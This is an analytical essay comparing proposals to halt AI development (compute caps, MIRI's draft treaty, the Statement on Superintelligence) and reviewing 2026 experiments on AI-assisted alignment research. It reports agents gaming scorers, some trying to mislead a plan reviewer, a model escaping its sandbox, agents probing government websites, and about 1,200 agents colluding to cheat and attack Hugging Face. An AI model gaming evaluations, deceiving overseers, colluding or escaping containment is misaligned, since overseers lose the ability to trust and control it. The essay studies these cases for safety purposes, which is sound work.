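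In the debate, Tegmark described a study he did with three MIT students of a popular plan in which people control a superintelligence through a chain of AI systems, each supervising a stronger one. They calculated that control would fail 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Such calculations can give researchers reasons to reject a method before anyone builds the system. It would be harder to use them to persuade researchers that a method works, because they rest on assumptions about systems nobody has seen. As thezvi noted, nobody may ever be able to prove a superintelligence safe, and the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

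The seriousness of Ball's objection depends on how the statement is read. The literal reading would let researchers build and test any system short of superintelligence, which would give them plenty of evidence, though perhaps not about the last step. The precautionary reading would require them to reach a consensus using much weaker systems, and the ban could last for decades. Consensus is easier to reach under the literal reading because it lets people get much closer to the danger.

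### Who would enforce it?

Ball argued that unless countries coordinate, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. But he feared that coordination could lead to a global body with essentially unchecked power, or a cartel of governments that develops the technology itself. His nightmare was a tyranny in which a small group controls the AI and most people have little say, and he thought licensing made that more likely.

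In response, thezvi complained that this leaves only two choices, building superintelligence as fast as possible or accepting a world government, and that critics had offered no third option. Other defenders pointed out that countries already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Tegmark expected governments to act out of self-interest. He thought that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it, and that American security officials were starting to see the same threat.

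If so, much of the enforcement could be national. But the argument holds only while governments believe that nobody can control a superintelligence. A government whose own laboratory claimed it could control one would have a reason to build it, and its rivals would have a reason to suspect it of doing so in secret. MIRI's inspectors are meant to prevent that situation. International enforcement also looks hard to get for now, since at the United Nations in September 2026 Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

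### What the institute has asked for since

In March 2026 the institute helped coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 34 principles. Its endorsers included PauseAI, ControlAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and MIRI's Malo Bourgon. It repeats the 2025 statement's prohibition and both conditions for lifting it, except that scientists must now agree that superintelligence "can" be done safely, rather than that it "will" be. This condition is easier to meet because scientists would only need to be convinced that a safe method exists. Under the 2025 wording, they would also need confidence that the companies building superintelligence would use the method properly.

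The Declaration is stricter about AI systems short of superintelligence. Its endorsers oppose designing systems that can replicate themselves, resist shutdown or "autonomously self-improve", and this principle includes no condition for lifting the prohibition. They also want independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability isn't obvious. These principles would cover some systems that the 2025 statement, read literally, would not prohibit.

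By September 2026 the institute was asking governments to act on self-improvement directly. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. He also wanted companies to guarantee that systems are safe and controllable before development as well as before release, and countries to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Four days later his colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, made the milder request that governments press companies to restrict such self-improvement until researchers had worked out how to do it safely. He did not mention public support. He also urged countries to invest in technology to verify what AI chips are doing,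 so that the United States and China could one day make a deal.

These demands are closer to the precautionary reading, and they could affect AI-assisted alignment research. Suppose an AI finds a training method that makes models more honest, and its developer uses the method on the next model. If a person reviews the method and decides whether to use it, the Declaration probably wouldn't prohibit the project, because of the word "autonomously". But neither Aguirre nor Brakel defined recursive self-improvement, so a regulator who read their demands broadly could stop it.

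## How do the five lines compare, and have AI systems already passed them?

By December 2026, developers had passed three of the five halt lines. The other two depend on judgements about what a model is like, and no public evidence shows that today's models have passed either.

| Proposal | What it measures | Where the line falls | What may continue | What lifts the halt | The strongest models of late 2026 |
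|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter (2023) | power relative to GPT-4, with no number | just above GPT-4 | use of existing systems, and work to make them safer | shared safety protocols, after at least six months | far past it |
| PauseAI (figures of February 2025) | parameters, training compute or expected test score; any one is enough | 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or 86% on MMLU | narrow AI, existing models, approved training runs | a good enough consensus that people can build aligned AI | past it |
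| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | compute in each training run, plus a research ban | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for further training of old ones | running existing models, smaller training runs | nothing fixed; MIRI suggests a years-long record in alignment, among other things | past it |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (2025) | evidence that a model is misaligned | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | weaker models whose reasoning people can read | a safety case the company accepts while a rival catches up | short of Agent-4 |
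| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | an outcome | AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | everything short of that, read literally | scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | short of it |

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP. That count relies on estimates because developers seldom publish their training compute.

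### How far does a line in FLOP move?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, using an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold each year, matching GPT-4 three years later would take a twenty-seventh of that, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below MIRI's limit of 10^24. So although the limit is a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, the draft may still have allowed new models of about GPT-4's ability in the year MIRI published it, provided the inspectors approved the methods.

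After four years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, one FLOP in late 2026 achieves as much as 81 FLOP did in 2022. A training run of 10^24 FLOP is then equivalent to a 2022 run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, four times GPT-4's total. A run at PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to forty times GPT-4's total.

The threefold rate comes from a study of 2012 to 2023 that looked mainly at pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a member of MIRI's governance team, covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and finds a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model's ability. The paper measures it by fitting a line through the most compute-efficient models of their time. The table applies each rate to GPT-4.

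| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute to match GPT-4 in 2025 | Below MIRI's ban (10^24) after | Below MIRI's permission threshold (10^22) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 16-fold | 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 9 × 10^19 FLOP | 9 months | 1.9 years |

At 16-fold, anyone with a small cluster could by now train a GPT-4 equivalent without asking permission. The 60-fold row can't be right over such a long period. It implies that a single A100 chip could train a GPT-4 equivalent in half a week, with less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Nobody has come close to that. Some of the measured gain is probably also not real, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests.

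Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed in an exchange with the author that threefold is too low for catch-up progress, but he doubted the method. The author's looser estimate there was roughly 10- to 30-fold a year. At 10-fold, a GPT-4 equivalent would have needed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in 2025, still just above the level at which MIRI's inspectors would take an interest.

Which rate of progress matters depends on the danger. Catch-up progress is the right measure if the fear is that someone will reproduce an existing ability with few resources. It is a poor guide to how fast a capped developer could reach abilities that no model has yet, partly because followers can train on the outputs of the stronger model they are chasing. MIRI's research ban would slow both catch-up and progress toward new abilities, but its draft would leave existing models in use, so followers could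 still learn from them.

### Does compute still measure the right thing?

A common objection to compute limits is that developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI supplied good evidence for this in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or word fragment in text it has not seen. The published figures are the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, GPT-4 was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely continuations.

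In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates that over the same period the length of software task OpenAI's best model could complete half the time rose from a few minutes to about six hours. A halt line based on pre-training would have reflected almost none of this progress.

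MIRI's draft addresses the reinforcement learning half of the objection by counting every process that changes a model's parameters. By MIRI's figures, DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for the reasoning model R1, which it built by further training V3. The difference is several times the draft's 10^23 limit on modifying an existing model. If V3 had predated the agreement, turning it into R1 the same way would have been illegal.

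Gains from inference are harder to limit because they require no further training. Suppose an existing model solves a certain kind of programming problem one time in ten, and a program can check the answers. An operator who runs the model fifty times and keeps an answer that passes will succeed in about 99.5% of cases. Scher and colleagues accept that the reasoning models OpenAI began releasing in 2024 are an early sign that AI may come to depend less on huge training runs. They reply that the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could get worse if they wait. They also chose to leave existing chips and models in use as a compromise between safety and cost, and so accepted some gains from inference.

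The objection may now be weakening. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pre-training started to improve again with GPT-5.3, with a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. A cap on compute constrains a developer that needs bigger pre-training runs to get ahead.

### What would a later signing date freeze?

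Under MIRI's draft, the signing date would determine which models people could keep using, and METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much that matters. METR gives models tasks that it knows take skilled people minutes or hours, then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. That length is the model's time horizon at that success rate.

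METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that GPT-4 could complete tasks of 3.5 minutes with 50% success. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the same month MIRI published its draft, reached 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is about 12 hours, and in May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. An agreement signed that spring would have left the world with assistants that could handle tasks at least three times as long as those of the previous November.

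These figures overstate the models' abilities in some ways. At 80% success, Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 27 minutes and Opus 4.6's to 70 minutes. The tests are mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any 12-hour job. METR also has few long tasks. The January update raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR still considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the test can't rank the best models of late 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute.

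A government signing now would have to decide what to do about models that no outsider has used, which the draft barely addresses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If "existing" models include those three, the agreement would preserve systems stronger than anything on sale. Negotiations would also give every company a reason to finish its largest training run before the deadline.

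Delay also makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they recognize AI's military and political importance. More chips will also have spread by then. Their strongest reason for signing early is still the need to police inference once AI can do much of AI research.

### Are AI systems already speeding up AI research?

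Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI now does some of their research. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

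The share of work that AI leads doesn't show how much faster the work goes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speedup directly. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing researchers and reviewing internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

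The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes every developer's models. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster.

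Staff impressions are a much worse guide. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest model let them work about 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was too small and too loosely framed to show much about the overall risk.

The multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithms, which account for about half of all progress. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it has raised the overall pace to 1.8 times the old rate, which would require algorithmic progress to be about 2.6 times as fast. In the scenario, Agent-1 reaches a multiplier of 2 in late 2026 and Agent-2 has 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be slightly ahead of the scenario. The same rough calculation with METR's range gives 1.5 to 4. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating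 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the result several months ahead of the scenario.

Agent-4 is still some way off. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But MIRI's draft could fail before AI research is fully automated, because it assumes that running existing models won't speed up the path to superintelligence much. That assumption now looks doubtful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

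If that is right, an agreement signed in December 2026 would need more than the November 2025 text provides, such as a way for inspectors to find the queries that ask for better algorithms among the billions sent to existing models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme case, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that hardware limits no longer constrain it. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that finding.

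### The lines that companies drew in 2026

The laboratories began halting some of their own work in 2026, after declining to pause in 2023. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported a second pause, which began after OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites and was to last until the company was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

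Of the five proposals, the slowdown in *AI 2027* is the closest match to OpenAI's pause. In both cases, a model's behaviour triggered the halt, the company decided when to resume, and rivals carried on. But the evidence differed, because OpenAI's systems broke out of their limits and left traces that people could find, while Agent-4 hides its aims from the people studying it.

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei announced the delay in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and the passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that no safety incident prompted it. The essay still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In September, Amodei had argued in *We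 Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI, without saying where they should stop.

The halt is narrow because smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The newsletter also found that the company's share prospectus had listed a delay of "more than a month" in October as a risk to investors. The delay is probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but only Anthropic decides when it ends.

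In the same essay, Amodei introduced a second kind of line, which limits what people may do with a finished model. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, so alignment researchers would have the strongest model first. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work, and a method that makes models both more honest and more useful could count as either safety or capabilities work.

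In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much delay each of these measures would cause.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

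These are medians of very wide ranges. The six-week halt in pre-training does far less. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead without the field as a whole slowing down.

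Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China. One deal he would accept is Plan S, for which he links to MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

Pachocki's proposal is closer to the older compute limits. He wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity, along with other measurements, that they won't cross until people's ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Better pre-training algorithms would not weaken a perplexity limit, because perplexity measures the trained model's predictions, not the compute used to train it. The limit would still miss gains from post-training, so one set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved up to GPT-5.2. Scores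 also depend on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces, which makes companies hard to compare. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal specifies neither the milestone nor who would verify it.

OpenAI says it saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 without knowing what they will be. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Such a cap would be much further up the scale, taking effect only after developers had crossed the line in the Statement on Superintelligence.

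## How much alignment research could AI do under each line?

The AI models of 2026 have produced the strongest results in AI-assisted alignment research so far. If each proposal had taken effect on the day it came out, PauseAI's treaty and MIRI's draft would have kept those models from alignment researchers, and the Future of Life Institute's letter would at least have delayed them. The slowdown in *AI 2027* and the Statement on Superintelligence, read literally, would have let researchers use all of them.

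How much an AI can contribute depends on the task as well as the model. Some alignment problems can be scored. Wen, Qiu and colleagues call these "outcome-gradable" in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. For example, a researcher can retrain a model, then use a standard test to see whether it lies less often. On such problems, an AI agent (a model that can use a computer and work through many steps without help) can try a hundred ideas and keep the best. Other problems have no such test. For example, nobody can run a program to find out whether a method for detecting lies would still work on a much smarter model, so somebody has to judge the argument that it would.

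### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

On 9 May 2023, seven weeks after the date on the open letter, OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to automate part of alignment research. The researchers used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much weaker GPT-2. A neuron is a small unit inside the network that produces a number, its activation, for each word or word fragment the model reads. Interpretability researchers had mostly examined neurons by hand, which is impractical for large models.

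The Decoder describes three steps:

1. GPT-4 saw passages of text with the neuron's activations marked, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations.
3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. The closer the match, the higher the score, up to 1.

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, that humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. The method also worked less well on larger models, the ones people most need to understand, though more capable explainer models got higher scores.

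A high score didn't guarantee a correct explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put GPT-4's explanations through two harder tests. If a neuron represents years, as an explanation might claim, it should activate on every mention of a year and on nothing else, and changing its activation should change how the model handles years. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the claimed causal effect.

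The letter would have allowed all of this, because GPT-4 already existed. The study is probably a fair sample of the help available at that line, which was cheap labour on a huge scale whose results people had to check. GPT-4 might have done more with better tools, but it could handle only tasks of a few minutes in METR's tests, so it couldn't have run experiments by itself for long.

### Open models near the compute limits

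MIRI's draft and PauseAI's treaty would still let developers train new models, up to 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. The closest existing examples are open-weight models, and many of the strongest are Chinese. Those released in 2026 may well be above both limits. The evidence on how well these models do research comes from general science and AI research, not alignment.

*ResearchClawBench* (2026) tested AI systems on 40 tasks in ten fields, each of which required rediscovering a scientific result from start to finish. Two open models led all other models in one field each, GLM-5.1 in chemistry and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in materials science. These leads meant little because every system did badly. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 20.7 points, and the best agent averaged 21.5.

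*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had agents write whole AI research papers, which an automated reviewer then scored. Papers by Kimi Code, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 4.24, compared with 4.93 for OpenAI's Codex and 5.45 for Anthropic's Claude Code. A score of 6 would have met the acceptance threshold of ICLR, a leading AI conference. About a fifth of Claude Code's papers scored at least 6, and none of Kimi Code's did.

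The reviewer is a poor judge of quality, though. It gave human papers that ICLR had accepted an average score of 5.59 and those ICLR had rejected 5.34. The gap between Kimi Code and Claude Code is almost five times as large, so it probably reflects a real difference in quality, but the scores can't show whether any of the papers was worth writing. The safest conclusion is that open models could handle parts of a research project in 2026 but were behind the best closed models at completing a whole one.

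### Research with a score

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong student would get 80% if it learned from the correct answers. The student learns from the teacher's answers instead, mistakes included. If it still reaches 75%, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%, and scores 0.75.

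In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a pair of small open models and scored 0.23. AI agents ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student model worse at code.

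The 0.97 figure overstates the agents' performance. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some also cheated. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching how the score changed. The researchers disqualified these entries but had not predicted any of the tricks. When they tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, but the agents also tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they had.

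In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on problems closer to everyday alignment work. The agents tried to fix ten known failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request).

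For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip to retrain a small open model. The agents couldn't use answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public tests by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

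share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a method raises a model's test score from 0.40 to 0.85, it has closed 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75%, of the gap to a perfect 1. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. If the score on just one test doesn't improve, the method's total is zero, so an agent can't win by doing very well on a single test.

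The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The retrained models also did better in almost every case when the researchers tested them with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour.

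For comparison, 28 alignment researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues point out that the agents and the humans did not compete on equal terms. The humans couldn't see how well their ideas worked and revise them, as researchers normally do. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so luck made it look better. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, by Anthropic's account.

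The agents mostly improved methods that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts used one known technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a single trial without the usual literature review before the experiments, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference. When a judge model accepted only novel methods, the result in Petri was much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. This is good evidence that AI can pick, combine and tune known methods faster than people can, but weaker evidence that it can invent new ones.

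Chen and colleagues caught the AI agent cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that checked its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

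These experiments need very little training compute. They use an H200, which is about as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so half an hour at full speed is about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. MIRI's draft requires no permission below 10^22 FLOP, more than 5,000 times as much. Even all 1,601 attempts together would total about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

### Can a weaker model align a stronger one?

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what the laboratories hope to do. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's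 alignment training, reaches 72%.

The result is less remarkable than it looks for so little data, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. In the main experiment, Petri had been a separate check. The released model also has to behave well in many situations outside the ten failures. And the weaker model was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 on an index of general capability where Opus 4.8 scores 158. The gap is much wider in *AI 2027*, where the researchers need Safer-2 to judge a model whose thoughts no human can read.

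MIRI's limits on retraining existing models probably wouldn't have stopped this experiment either. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word fragment. If the model had a trillion parameters and each example was 10,000 fragments long, one pass through the data would take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Anthropic hasn't published the real numbers, but the total would have to be about 70 times larger than this estimate to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a permit would be needed.

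The larger uncertainty is whether the improvements last, because Chen and colleagues didn't test whether they survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their agents could also work only on failures that already had a test, which new or rare failures lack. Chen and colleagues expect feedback to slow down too, because some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and agents can't try hundreds of ideas at that pace. The first version of the study, on Anthropic's blog, was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which replaces "Reliably" with "Well-characterized", fits the evidence better.

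### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, two research questions that have no score. The questions came from other researchers' papers that were not yet published, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

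An agent had six days on each question, $3,000 to run the model, and extra money for chips. The original authors then graded each resulting paper as they would a conference submission. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Their first ideas resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents did poorly when those ideas ran into difficulty. On the personas question, the agent had planned up to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five. On the other question, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and then argued that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

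The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The personas agent found that training on only the *style* of such answers did not have this effect, which Kirgis and colleagues considered potentially interesting.

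A stronger setup didn't help much. The researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the software OpenAI built for it. The agent used better data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for the large experiments it needed.

The test covered only two questions, and the judges knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Still, the failures were clear enough that a more sympathetic judge would probably have rejected the papers too. Twelve collaborators had forecast the result beforehand, and their median estimate gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nearly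 all of them also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports something similar for shorter tasks inside the company. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome, so the figures probably favour work that is easy to check. They cover all kinds of AI research, with no separate figure for alignment.

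### Which parts of alignment research have a score?

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, making a particular model better behaved, and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects AI to take over the experiments first. He counts designing tests as conceptual work, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. They often find it the hardest part.

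In the study by Chen and colleagues, people had already decided what counts as deception and built tests for it, and Opus 4.8 worked from there. On the questions Kirgis and colleagues set, the agent had to decide for itself what evidence would answer them, and it did this badly. Anthropic draws a similar lesson from its own experiment and expects the bottleneck to move from having ideas to checking them.

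*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-assisted alignment could fail even if no AI tried to sabotage it. The research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AIs noticed, and a laboratory would then build the next model with false confidence. The experiments give this worry some support. When Opus 4.8 drew a bad conclusion about tables of data, the mistake was obvious to someone who had spent months on that question, but nobody yet knows the hardest alignment problems well enough to spot mistakes that easily.

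But errors are easier to catch in some places than others. The agents' AI reviewers rejected the bad papers, but Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, because they had no good paper by an agent for comparison. Testing AI reviewers on a mix of sound and subtly flawed alignment papers would help answer this.

### When agents go after the scorer

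The scored experiments rely on agents that try very hard to raise the score, which can go badly wrong without close supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking exercises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to communicate and helped each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

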